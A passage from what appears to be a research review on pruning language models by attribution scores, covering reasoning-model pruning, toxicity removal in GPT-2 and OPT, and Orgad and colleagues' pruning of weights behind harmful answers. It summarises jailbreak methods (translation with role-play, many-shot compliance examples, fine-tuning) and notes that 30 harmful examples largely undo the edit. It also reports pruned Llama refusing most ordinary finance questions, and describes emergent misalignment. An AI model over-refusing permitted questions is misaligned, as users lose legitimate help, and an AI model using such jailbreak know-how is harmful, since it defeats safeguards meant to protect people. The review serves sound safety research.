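| Llama-3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 81.1 | 68.7 / 74.2 | 43.9 / 70.8 | 8.5 / 30.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 6.23 | 8.37 / 8.44 | 8.70 / 9.57 | 55.6 / 428.2 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 42.9 | 46.4 / 45.7 | 43.6 / 44.4 | 11.5 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 64.3 | 65.1 / 65.3 | 63.8 / 64.8 | 49.5 / 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 55.2 | 34.0 / 34.2 | 34.9 / 33.4 | 44.7 / 52.6 |
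| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 6.20 | 5.83 / 5.85 | 5.89 / 5.93 | 9.82 / 10.5 |

CAP did better than Wanda in nine of twelve comparisons when 10 or 20 percent of the weights were deleted. Its largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, where Llama scored 70.8 percent with CAP and 43.9 percent with Wanda. On Mistral, the two methods never differed by more than 1.5 points at these levels.

Some of these figures seem unreliable. Llama's GSM8K score after pruning with Wanda rose from 59.5 to 72.1 percent when the share of deleted weights doubled. Mistral lost about 20 points on ARC-Challenge after the lightest pruning, then regained much of the loss after the heaviest. The test counted only answers in a prescribed format on the last line, so a model could lose marks for formatting alone. This would explain why CAP scored 6.9 percent on yes/no questions, far below guessing.

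The choice of baselines is a bigger problem. Wanda may have been unusually weak here, since its perplexity was 55.6, while Hatefi and colleagues got 9.86 when they pruned the base version of Llama-3-8B by the same amount, using web text. There was also no magnitude baseline. CAP starts from weight size, so only that comparison could show whether the head scores added anything. Sheth and colleagues blame Llama's collapse at 50 percent on the rough scores for feed-forward weights, but pure magnitude pruning also failed on the base model at that level.

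### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

Mishra (2026) tested whether scores like these can be trusted in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*. The experiments used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two ordinary chat models of the same sizes, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four are based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

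For each model, Mishra collected 128 GSM8K problems that the model had solved, along with its chains of thought. Each head's score was the rise in loss when its average output replaced its actual output. Mishra then removed the lowest-scoring heads entirely and tested the model on about 500 new problems. Accuracy stays near its original level as more heads are removed, then drops steeply, so comparing two rankings at an arbitrary pruning level could miss the difference between them. Mishra compared them at the point where accuracy halves, which was reached when 12 to 15 percent of the heads had been removed.

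The experimenter has to choose which tokens to compute the loss on. Tests grade the final answer, but the model has usually already stated it in the chain of thought. If the working ends with "so 18 eggs are left", the model only has to copy the 18. The loss on answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, meaning the model typically gave the right token a probability of at least 99.6 percent.

Removing a head that the model needs for arithmetic barely changes this loss, because the input text already contains the finished arithmetic. Almost every head therefore scores close to zero, which Mishra calls saturation. A single head held 97 percent of the total importance in one distilled model and 99.6 percent in the other. Pruning by these scores keeps that head and chooses among the others almost arbitrarily.

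Mishra compared this ranking with one based on the loss over the chain of thought. The last column shows how many percentage points better the reasoning-token ranking did, with a 95 percent interval.

| Model | Heads removed | Unpruned accuracy | Advantage of scoring reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0% | 27.6 (18.8 to 37.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44 of 336 | 74.0% | 32.2 (26.4 to 38.6) |
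| Distilled 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2% | −1.1 (−18.6 to 21.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 118 of 784 | 91.2% | 20.5 (−7.4 to 38.4) |

On both 1.5B models, scoring the reasoning worked better in all five draws of calibration problems. The 7B results are inconclusive. Mishra made only three draws at that size, and on the distilled model they gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points.

The size of the gap at 1.5B is hard to interpret because accuracy falls so steeply at this point that a few heads can make a large difference. Mishra tested the answer-token ranking only at this level, so it isn't clear how many heads could have been removed safely using that ranking.

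Saturation also can't be the whole explanation. As a control, Mishra scored the answer tokens with the chain of thought deleted from the text. This raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65, so the scores were no longer saturated, but the ranking was just as poor. Scoring the reasoning beat this control by 27.6 and 35.9 points on the two 1.5B models. Any score based on answer tokens alone probably misses the components that produce the reasoning.

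In the magnitude baseline, removing the 40 heads with the smallest weights left the distilled 1.5B model with 1.2 percent accuracy, and the other three models also ended at or near zero. Scores based on reasoning tokens therefore contain information that weight size does not.

Experiments that prune individual weights support computing scores on reasoning text in 7B models too. When Lucas and colleagues calibrated on maths problems without solutions, their pruned 7B model scored 81.2 percent. Adding the model's own chains of thought raised this to 90.0 percent and cut the test time from 116 minutes to 35. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) also found that a model's own reasoning was the best calibration text on most benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, calibrating on the model's own reasoning gave a score 10.7 points higher than using other maths reasoning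 data.

Mishra does not say that CAP scores saturated answers. CAP's target text is not the model's own chain of thought followed by an answer, so the leak does not arise in the same way.

### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

Mishra also warns that perplexity can hide the damage from pruning, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. On the distilled 1.5B model, pruning by the answer-token ranking raised the loss on reasoning text by 3.18 more than pruning by the reasoning-token ranking did. The resulting perplexity was about 24 times as high, a difference an engineer would be unlikely to miss. Perplexity and accuracy gave clearly opposite results only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the difference in accuracy was uncertain.

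Other experiments show more clearly that perplexity is an unreliable guide to accuracy. When 20 percent of Llama's weights were deleted, pruning with CAP gave a worse perplexity than pruning with Wanda but a score 27 points higher on ARC-Challenge. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) compared perplexity with accuracy in compressed models and found a correlation of 0.77 on one benchmark but only 0.20 on BoolQ. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks the option with the lowest loss, so compression that raises the loss on every option equally worsens perplexity without changing the choice. A slight shift towards one wrong option can change the choice while barely affecting perplexity.

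The type of task also matters. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested compressed models on financial tasks. Ranking the models by perplexity on Wikipedia text correctly ordered their performance on classification but not on questions that required calculation.

Long reasoning adds another difficulty because a model writing its own chain of thought has to continue from its own mistakes. Engineers compute perplexity on existing text, so an error at one token does not affect the text that follows. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, deleted 60 percent of the weights of the distilled 7B model. When given competition problems and the original model's reasoning, the pruned model still assigned a probability of about 96 percent to the end-of-reasoning marker at the right place.

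When the pruned model wrote its own reasoning, it often failed to stop. On maths problems that the original model had solved, 16.8 percent of its attempts were still running after 16,384 tokens, compared with 3.8 percent when only half of the weights had been removed. The share of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. About 41 percent of the unfinished attempts on the full test already contained the right answer, typically an eighth of the way through, but the model had kept checking or repeating itself.

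Mishra's experiment cut off every attempt at 1,024 tokens. After pruning by answer tokens, only 56 to 64 percent of outputs had the expected format, compared with over 97 percent after pruning by reasoning tokens. Some of the 28 to 32 points of lost accuracy may therefore come from models that failed to finish or present an answer, rather than from worse reasoning.

### Why single neurons are too small to score

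If scores work for heads, ranking individual neurons might allow more precise pruning. Mishra tried this on the distilled 1.5B model, which has 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward layers. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss on reasoning text by 0.000024. A disturbance about the size of ordinary rounding error changed the loss by 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were too small to measure.

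The scores also failed to reproduce for single neurons and small groups. Mishra computed them on two halves of the calibration set. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons and 0.37 for groups of 30. It reached 0.78 for groups of 100 and stayed above 0.8 for larger ones.

Adding up individual scores did not predict the effect of removing a group. Mishra tested 50 groups of 100 neurons each. The sum of the neurons' individual effects was negative for every group, which predicted a lower loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50. The sum was also typically about ten times as large in magnitude as the real effect.

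Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. Interactions like those described for max(a, b) could certainly make a group's effect differ from the sum of its neurons' individual effects, but measurement error could also explain the result. If rounding shifted each measurement by just −0.00001, the sum over 100 neurons would shift by −0.001. A small constant error would also explain why the sums were negative every time. Under either explanation, ranking single neurons by this method is unreliable.

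The gradient-based estimates from attribution patching failed the check Mishra had set, because their rank correlation with the measured effects of single neurons was 0.65.

### Separating reasoning from general importance

Mishra tried to identify components that serve reasoning in particular, so that engineers could protect them, by subtracting each component's importance for other text from its importance for reasoning. For attention heads, this contrastive score was mostly noise. For example, if a head scores 10.0 on reasoning and 9.8 on other text, and each figure could be off by 0.3, the difference of 0.2 is smaller than its likely error. The contrastive ranking differed from the plain ranking about as much as contrastive rankings computed on different data differed from each other.

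For neurons, Mishra removed the top-ranked groups and measured the rise in loss on reasoning text:

| Share of neurons removed | Highest plain importance | Highest reasoning-specific importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 1.47 |

Removing random groups of neurons raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085. Removing the top 1 percent by plain importance did at least eight times as much damage as removing any random group, which is good evidence that scores can identify groups of important neurons. Removing the reasoning-specific groups did less damage at every level, so protecting them would preserve less of the model's reasoning.

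Mishra concludes that the components that matter for reasoning are largely the ones that matter in general. Establishing this for the neurons would also require measuring the damage to other text, because a group whose removal harmed reasoning somewhat less but left everything else intact would still be specific to reasoning.

Experiments on removing attention heads have had mixed results. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing about 1 percent of heads, chosen for their role in logical deduction, hurt performance on artificial logic problems more than removing 3 percent at random. On the MMLU exam questions, removing any one type of these heads did about as much damage as the random removal. This suggests that the heads are somewhat specialised, though the random baseline averaged only three runs.

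In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) removed 5 to 10 heads at a time from the same two distilled models that Mishra studied. In the 1.5B model, removing heads that had become active through reasoning training lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, from 30.0 to 26.6 percent. Removing heads identified on general-knowledge quiz questions reduced this and every other score they measured to zero, so those heads were more important for maths than the supposed reasoning heads.

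Contrastive scores can still help with the narrower goal of shortening a model's reasoning. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, compared neuron activity on long and short correct solutions to the same problem. They preferentially deleted neurons that were clearly more active on the long solutions, but protected those with high general importance. After further training to shorten its reasoning, the model used 8 to 22 percent fewer reasoning tokens than one pruned without contrastive scores and trained in the same way. Accuracy stayed within half a point.

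### Random heads as a baseline

One head in each distilled model had dominated the saturated scores, so Mishra removed only that head. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.4 to 2.6 percent at 1.5B and from 68.8 to 1.4 percent at 7B. For comparison, Mishra removed three random heads from the early layers, one at a time. At 1.5B, no removal lowered accuracy by more than 3.2 points. At 7B, two removals made almost no difference, but the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points.

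Mishra treats this probe as preliminary and draws no conclusion from it. The 7B average of 14.9 points is not representative of any of the three random heads, and if the third had not been drawn, the dominant head would have looked unique. The probe also did not distinguish a loss of reasoning from a collapse of the output format. Mishra recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers.

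Testing a random sample of heads could miss a rare critical one. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed heads one at a time from four layers of several models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, removing one of the 28 heads in the first layer cut accuracy on algebra problems from 97 to 36 percent, while no other head in that layer had a similar effect. A random sample of three heads from that layer would miss the critical one 89 percent of the time, and a sample of ten would miss it 64 percent of the time. When a layer has only 28 heads, testing all of them is safer than sampling.

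A random baseline is more informative when the experimenter removes many heads and tracks how performance falls. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, did this in Gemma3-12B, ranking heads by whether they mainly combine or preserve information. Reasoning accuracy fell most when they removed the combining heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the preserving heads first.

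### Larger models and harder problems

Mishra's firm results on pruning heads come from two 1.5B models and one school maths benchmark. A larger model might tolerate the loss of heads better, or the 7B experiment might have been too small to show the same effect. The results varied by 17.5 to 20.5 points from one calibration draw to the next, so reducing the standard error to five points would take roughly 12 to 17 draws instead of three.

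Before running the test, Mishra also predicted that removing heads based on answer-token scores would do the most harm in models where one head held most of the importance. Ranked by harm, the four models came out in nearly the opposite order. But both 7B models had more concentrated scores than their 1.5B counterparts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of concentration from that of size.

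Removing heads could affect performance on harder problems differently because they need longer reasoning, but the available results are noisy. Park and colleagues found that removing any one of the three groups of heads from the distilled 7B model raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 40.0 percent to between 50.0 and 53.3 percent. On a larger set of competition problems, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.2 points.

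Model design may matter as much as size. Many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-R1, are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward parts. A head's importance can then depend on which parts a token passes through, but CAP averages over all of them. In Sheth and colleagues' preliminary tests on one such model, CAP appeared to do worse than Wanda at every level of pruning, but they published no figures.

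## Pruning toxic and harmful output

To suppress toxic or harmful output, engineers delete the components that score highest for it, after discounting those that the model also needs for general text, whereas the experiments on reasoning models deleted the lowest-scoring components. This works better when some components mainly serve the unwanted output, because toxicity should then fall steeply at first while other abilities barely change. If the model uses the same components for insults and ordinary sentences, every reduction in toxicity should bring a proportional loss of ability.

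An experimenter can tell these cases apart by deleting more and more components and plotting one effect against the other. The result also depends on how thoroughly the experimenter tests for damage, because overlap with an untested ability will go unnoticed.

### Cutting connections in GPT-2

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried to make GPT-2 small less toxic by cutting connections between its components. They treated the model as a network of 158 nodes (the attention heads, the feed-forward layers, the input and the output) joined by 11,611 connections. They gave each connection an adjustable setting w, where 1 means intact and 0 means cut. The component at the receiving end then gets

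w · v + (1 − w) · μ

where v is the original signal and μ is its replacement, either zero or the signal's average value. They started with every w at 1 and left the model's own weights alone. They then trained the settings to minimise

L(ordinary text) − α · L(toxic text) + λ · (penalty for cuts)

The ordinary text came from web pages, and the toxic text came from 4chan forum posts that a classifier had scored above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. The penalty λ grew during training, so the search first found cuts that reduced toxicity and then dropped the less useful ones. The method adjusts all the settings together, so it can account for interactions that one-at-a-time scores miss.

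The search produced 12 cuts when the replacement value was zero and 84 when it was the average. Li and colleagues compared both versions with three ways of retraining the weights. Joint fine-tuning uses the first two terms of the same formula. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict toxic text badly and does nothing to preserve performance on ordinary text.

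| Model | Toxicity of completions | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 cuts | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 cuts | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

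The 12 cuts lowered the average toxicity of completions by 28 percent and hardly affected the model's performance on ordinary text. Joint fine-tuning removed almost all the toxicity, but it raised perplexity on ordinary text after a toxic passage from about 101 to 1,640, so the model would struggle to continue a news article that quotes an insult.

Some of the low toxicity scores may come from broken output. After gradient ascent, the model predicted ordinary text worse than uniform guessing over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8. The classifier still rated its completions as harmless.

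The cuts also did little to raise the loss on toxic text, which was Li and colleagues' goal. The 12 cuts raised it by only 0.07, and the 84 cuts lowered it. The edited models wrote fewer toxic completions, but they predicted existing toxic text about as well as before. Task arithmetic raised the loss more than the 12 cuts did, although Li and colleagues write that the 12 cuts beat task arithmetic on every measure.

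They did not cut 12 random connections for comparison, or fine-tune the edited models to see whether the toxicity returned.

In a smaller test in the same paper, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with each output neuron shared by two digits. They then cut 400 of its 38,000 connections to make it fail on the digit 3. Accuracy on new images of 3 fell from near-perfect to 21 percent, about the level of guessing, while average accuracy on the other nine digits fell from 99 to 97 percent. This average can hide overlap, because if the whole loss came from the digit that shared an output neuron with 3, accuracy on that digit would have dropped by about 18 points.

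### Deleting neurons and weights in OPT

Hatefi and colleagues used attribution scores to suppress toxicity and repetition in OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. For toxicity, they took 93 prompts to which the model's replies scored at least 0.9 on a toxicity classifier. For repetition, they had ChatGPT write prompts and kept 53 that produced repetitive replies. They measured repetition by dividing the number of different tokens in a reply by its total number of tokens, and the replies to all 53 prompts scored below 0.5. If words and full stops each count as one token, "I repeat myself. I repeat myself. I repeat myself." has 4 different tokens out of 12 and scores 0.33.

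The researchers ranked components by contrastive score, using 128 web texts as the general examples. To reduce toxicity, they removed 100 neurons, about 0.3 percent of those in the first part of each feed-forward layer. To reduce repetition, they removed about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03 percent, from the same parts of those layers.

Pruning by LRP scores made both behaviours less frequent on average, though the effect varied a lot between prompts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed about the same. Wanda and plain gradient scores gave only partial improvements. The comparison on single weights put Wanda at a disadvantage, because Hatefi and colleagues ranked its scores within each neuron's inputs but ranked the other two methods' scores across the whole model. Ranking within each neuron spreads deletions evenly, which makes it poorly suited to finding a few important weights. The pruned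 layers have 36,864 neurons, so removing 7,000 weights means removing less than one per neuron on average.

The results are hard to interpret because Hatefi and colleagues included no random baseline, measured the effect on the same prompts they had used for scoring, and assessed damage only by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

The missing random baseline matters more than usual here because the prompts were chosen so that every original reply scored at least 0.9 for toxicity on a scale that ends at 1. Almost any edit that changes the replies will therefore lower the average. Deleting 100 random neurons would have shown how much of the improvement came from this effect. One of Li and colleagues' results has the same problem. On prompts where GPT-2 had produced highly toxic text, the 12 cuts lowered toxicity from 0.944 to 0.567, a much larger drop than on toxic prompts in general.

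Perplexity is also a poor test of what these edits might damage. About half of the repetition prompts either ask for repetition, such as "Copy this:" and "Echo these words:", or are themselves repetitive, such as "Stop, stop, stop". Repeating is a reasonable response to these prompts, so the edit may have weakened the model's ability to copy text on request. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles would hardly reveal that, and neither would the repetition measure, which gives a perfect score to a string of unrelated words.

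Pruning against toxicity could similarly harm informal speech or dialects, which Wikipedia barely contains. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) shows that pruning for compression can affect some kinds of text more than others. Raising the share of weights deleted by magnitude from 10 to 60 percent increased perplexity from 31.5 to 73.7 on tweets in African American English and from 21.6 to 43.5 on a comparison set labelled as white, tripling the gap between the two groups.

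### Harmful answers in safety-trained models

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights a model uses to write a harmful answer when it fails to refuse. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Their harmful calibration set had 412 dangerous requests, with answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. The benign set had 412 ordinary instructions with answers. After excluding the weights that mattered for the benign set, they deleted between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

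The settings suggest considerable overlap between the two functions, at least in Llama. Llama's list of harmful candidates covered 0.004 percent of the weights, so the benign list must have protected roughly three quarters of those candidates. The overlap was smaller in the Qwen models, whose candidate lists covered at most 0.001 percent. Orgad and colleagues also note that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful answers but can't produce them alone, since a model that keeps only those weights stops working.

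Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on a separate set of dangerous requests, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. A classifier scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for full and specific help. These are the average scores before and after pruning under three attacks. For the attack with 256 examples, they used another set of 400 requests.

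| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning almost eliminated harmful answers under the first attack, but the Llama model remained vulnerable to the second. When the number of invented examples was cut from 256 to 16, the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, so pruning gave no protection with 16 examples.

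A harder test disabled each model's refusals and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. Pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. The pruned models often produced meaningless text in this test, such as the same letter over and over. Because the models could no longer refuse, these results are good evidence that pruning did more than encourage refusals. But two of the three models still gave a substantial amount of harmful help.

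### Damage to ordinary and related abilities

Pruning did limited damage on standard benchmarks. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 68 to 64 percent, and its average on reasoning and language tasks fell from 63 to 58 percent. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 4 points on each. Perplexity rose by 4 percent in Llama and 8 percent in Qwen. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

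Orgad and colleagues found much greater damage when they asked harmless questions about personal finance. They chose this topic because developers train models to refuse some financial requests, such as help with insider trading.

| Model | Refused, before → after | Apologised before answering, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% → 1.4% | 0% → 73.0% |
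| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% → 0.5% | 0% → 45.9% |

The pruned Llama refused most ordinary financial questions, but an engineer who checked only perplexity or general knowledge would probably have approved it. Among topics close to subjects that models learn to refuse, Orgad and colleagues tested only finance in this way. Medicine, chemistry and computer security are also close to such subjects, so they would be worth testing next.

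Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the pruned models still understood harm. They asked Llama and Qwen2.5-14B to explain why a request was harmful, and had another model grade the explanations from 1 to 5. Pruning lowered Llama's grade from 4.6 to 4.2 and Qwen's from 5.0 to 3.9. These losses are moderate compared with the drop in harmful answers, but to get these results they had to supply the first words of each explanation. Without those words, both pruned models refused to explain at least 99 percent of the time. Before pruning, Llama had refused half the time and Qwen almost never.

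The pruned Llama also became worse at recognising harmful requests, labelling 32 percent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 percent. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a model that understands harmful content but can't produce it would suit content moderation. Their results give this idea some support, but these pruned models would moderate poorly without further training.

### Transfer between types of harm

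To test whether different kinds of harmful answers depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues computed attribution scores on one category of harmful requests, pruned the model using those scores, and tested it on another category. They removed requests that belonged to both. For example, when they pruned against malware and tested on privacy, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning against any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others.

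The selected weights also overlapped far more between two harmful categories than between a harmful category and general knowledge. This comparison may exaggerate how separate harm is from knowledge, because the selection had already excluded weights that matter for ordinary instructions.

The selected weights were spread widely through each model. When Orgad and colleagues pruned only those in the first or second half of the layers, the effect was always weaker than when they pruned the full set. In Llama, pruning the selected weights in one stretch of 16 of the 32 layers matched the full effect, but no stretch of 8 layers that they tried came close. In the Qwen models, even the best stretch covering half the layers had a weaker effect than the full set.

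### Controls

When Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights matched for size, neither harmfulness nor ordinary abilities changed. This comparison therefore doesn't show how much damage a less precise method would do while reducing harm by the same amount.

The second control, pruning the weights that came next in the ranking, is more informative because it did reduce harmful answers. The reduction was smaller than from pruning the top-ranked weights, especially in the larger models and under stronger attacks. In Llama, pruning the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. In the Qwen models, it damaged general abilities less but reduced harmful answers much less. The ranking is therefore useful, though there is no sharp boundary between weights that support harmful answers and weights that don't.

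Orgad and colleagues also used their method to remove factual knowledge, to test whether it could isolate any given ability. It couldn't isolate factual knowledge. As accuracy on TriviaQA fell, the models' capacity for harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The researchers take this as a sign that harmful answers are unusually easy to separate from other abilities. However, a useful answer to a dangerous request requires facts, so removing factual knowledge should weaken it wherever the facts are stored. A better control would have tested whether an unrelated ability, such as arithmetic, survived the loss of factual knowledge.

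### Fine-tuning after pruning

When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, the models largely regained the ability to give harmful answers. The deleted weights therefore helped the models write such answers, but most of the underlying knowledge remained. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, similarly report that fine-tuning restored much of the accuracy that models specialised for mathematics and code had lost to pruning.

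The harmful answers that fine-tuning restored in pruned models were often less useful than those of unpruned models. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned Llama answered a request for a tool that generates fake business reviews with a list of technical features, while the pruned one gave a one-sentence description. The harmfulness classifier still gave the two answers similar scores, 0.95 and 0.81. When Orgad and colleagues had another model grade how useful the answers would be to a malicious user, unpruned models had a median of 9 out of 10, and pruned models received many more low grades. Pruning therefore had a lasting effect, but anyone able to fine-tune the model could undo most of it with little data.

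Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also weakened the edit, more in some models than in others. After this training, the pruned Llama was 88 percent less harmful than the unpruned one, but the pruned Qwen2.5-32B was only 32 percent less harmful. A company that fine-tunes a pruned model could unintentionally lose much of the benefit.

### How separable harmful functions are

Earlier work on other abilities suggests that how well an unwanted ability can be separated from the rest depends on what the engineer wants to remove and keep. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) ranked neurons by their average activation on the unwanted task divided by their activation on the task to be kept. They deleted 2 percent of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, in case backup neurons had taken over.

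In OPT-6.7B, pruning could lower accuracy on computer code by about 35 percent while lowering accuracy on general text by 5 percent. When the drop on code reached 80 percent, the drop on general text reached 20 percent. Code accuracy therefore fell by about seven points for each point lost on general text at first, and by about three points after that. This suggests that some neurons mainly serve code and that many others serve several tasks. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. In image classifiers, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising other things.

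For harmful answers, separability seems to grow with safety training. Orgad and colleagues measured the largest reduction in harmfulness that cost no more than 5 percentage points on TriviaQA, with the opening of a harmful answer supplied. In the original Llama-3.1-8B, before any training as a chat model, the reduction was 47.5 percent. In the chat version, it was 92.2 percent. Saved versions of another model, OLMo-3-7B, show the change across training stages:

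| Stage of OLMo-3-7B | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 37.1% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The last column shows that after fine-tuning on example answers, pruning helped mostly by making the model refuse more often, and the benefit shrank when the model could no longer refuse. Training on preferred answers, which teaches the model to choose a better reply over a worse one, seems to have made harmful answers themselves easier to remove. But the stages always came in the same order, so later versions also had more training overall. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a controlled experiment to establish which part of the training was responsible.

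Model size also matters. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion they could do so only with significant damage to the model. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave the best results. This makes the small losses reported in the earlier toxicity experiments harder to accept, since GPT-2 small and OPT-125M are far smaller and had no safety training. Toxic wording may be easier to remove than help with harmful requests, or the tests may have missed the damage.

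*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) searched for separate directions in a model's weights that encode safety and, according to Orgad and colleagues, found none. This result may be compatible with their own, because they selected weights one by one, whereas a direction combines changes to many weights at once. They also looked for the ability to produce harmful answers rather than the effects of safety training.

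Not all kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same weights. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow type of bad advice, such as risky investments, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues reduced this by pruning weights before the fine-tuning, which they chose using the bad advice of a model they had already fine-tuned. The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice but applied it less widely, and pruning weights chosen for one type of advice often reduced emergent misalignment from another. Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced it only occasionally and by much less. As a side effect, pruning weights chosen using dangerous advice about extreme sports made Qwen2.5-14B significantly worse at writing code.

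## Suppressing concepts through sparse autoencoder features

Pruning harms other abilities when the weights or neurons behind an unwanted behaviour also do something else. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find components with fewer overlapping roles. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that represents a model's activations as a sum of learned features, with only a few active on any one token. If each feature stood for a single concept, engineers could suppress that concept without affecting the model's other abilities.

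### From activations to features and back

Let x be the activations at one layer for one token. The autoencoder encodes x as feature activations a, then decodes those into an approximation x̂:

a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

The function σ sets negative or weak values to zero. Each feature i has a direction vᵢ, one column of W_dec, so x̂ is the sum of aᵢ · vᵢ over the active features, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty on active features. The features far outnumber the activations, with 64 times as many in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

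To suppress a concept, engineers give the selected features new activations aᵢ′:

edited x = x + Σ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) · vᵢ (sum over the selected features)

Ablation sets aᵢ′ to zero, while clamping sets it to a negative value, usually only where the feature is active. For a feature with an activation of 4, ablation subtracts 4 · vᵢ from x, and clamping to −20 subtracts 24 · vᵢ.

This formula keeps the reconstruction error, x − x̂, in the edited activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) adds the error back explicitly, whereas the formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) passes on only the decoder's output. Discarding the error can make the model's predictions much worse. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small six-layer language model. In one layer, x̂ captured 96 percent of the variance in x, but replacing x with x̂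 raised the loss by 0.58, which is a 79 percent increase in perplexity, before any feature was edited. Keeping the error avoids this damage, but it also keeps any trace of the concept that the autoencoder failed to capture.

Researchers score features by their effect or by their activity. The effect score is the same estimate used for neurons, −aᵢ · ∂L/∂aᵢ. The activity score compares how often or how strongly a feature is active on text about the concept with its activity on other text. The activity score can be computed without gradients, but it doesn't measure whether the feature influences the output.

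### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used effect scores in SHIFT, a method for correcting classifiers that rely on the wrong cue. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

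They kept the 67 features with the largest estimated effects on the classifier. To improve the estimates in early layers, they averaged the gradient over ten steps between each feature's activation and zero. They then inspected the texts that activated each feature most and the words it promoted. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including one that responded to female-related words in women's biographies, and set those 55 to zero.

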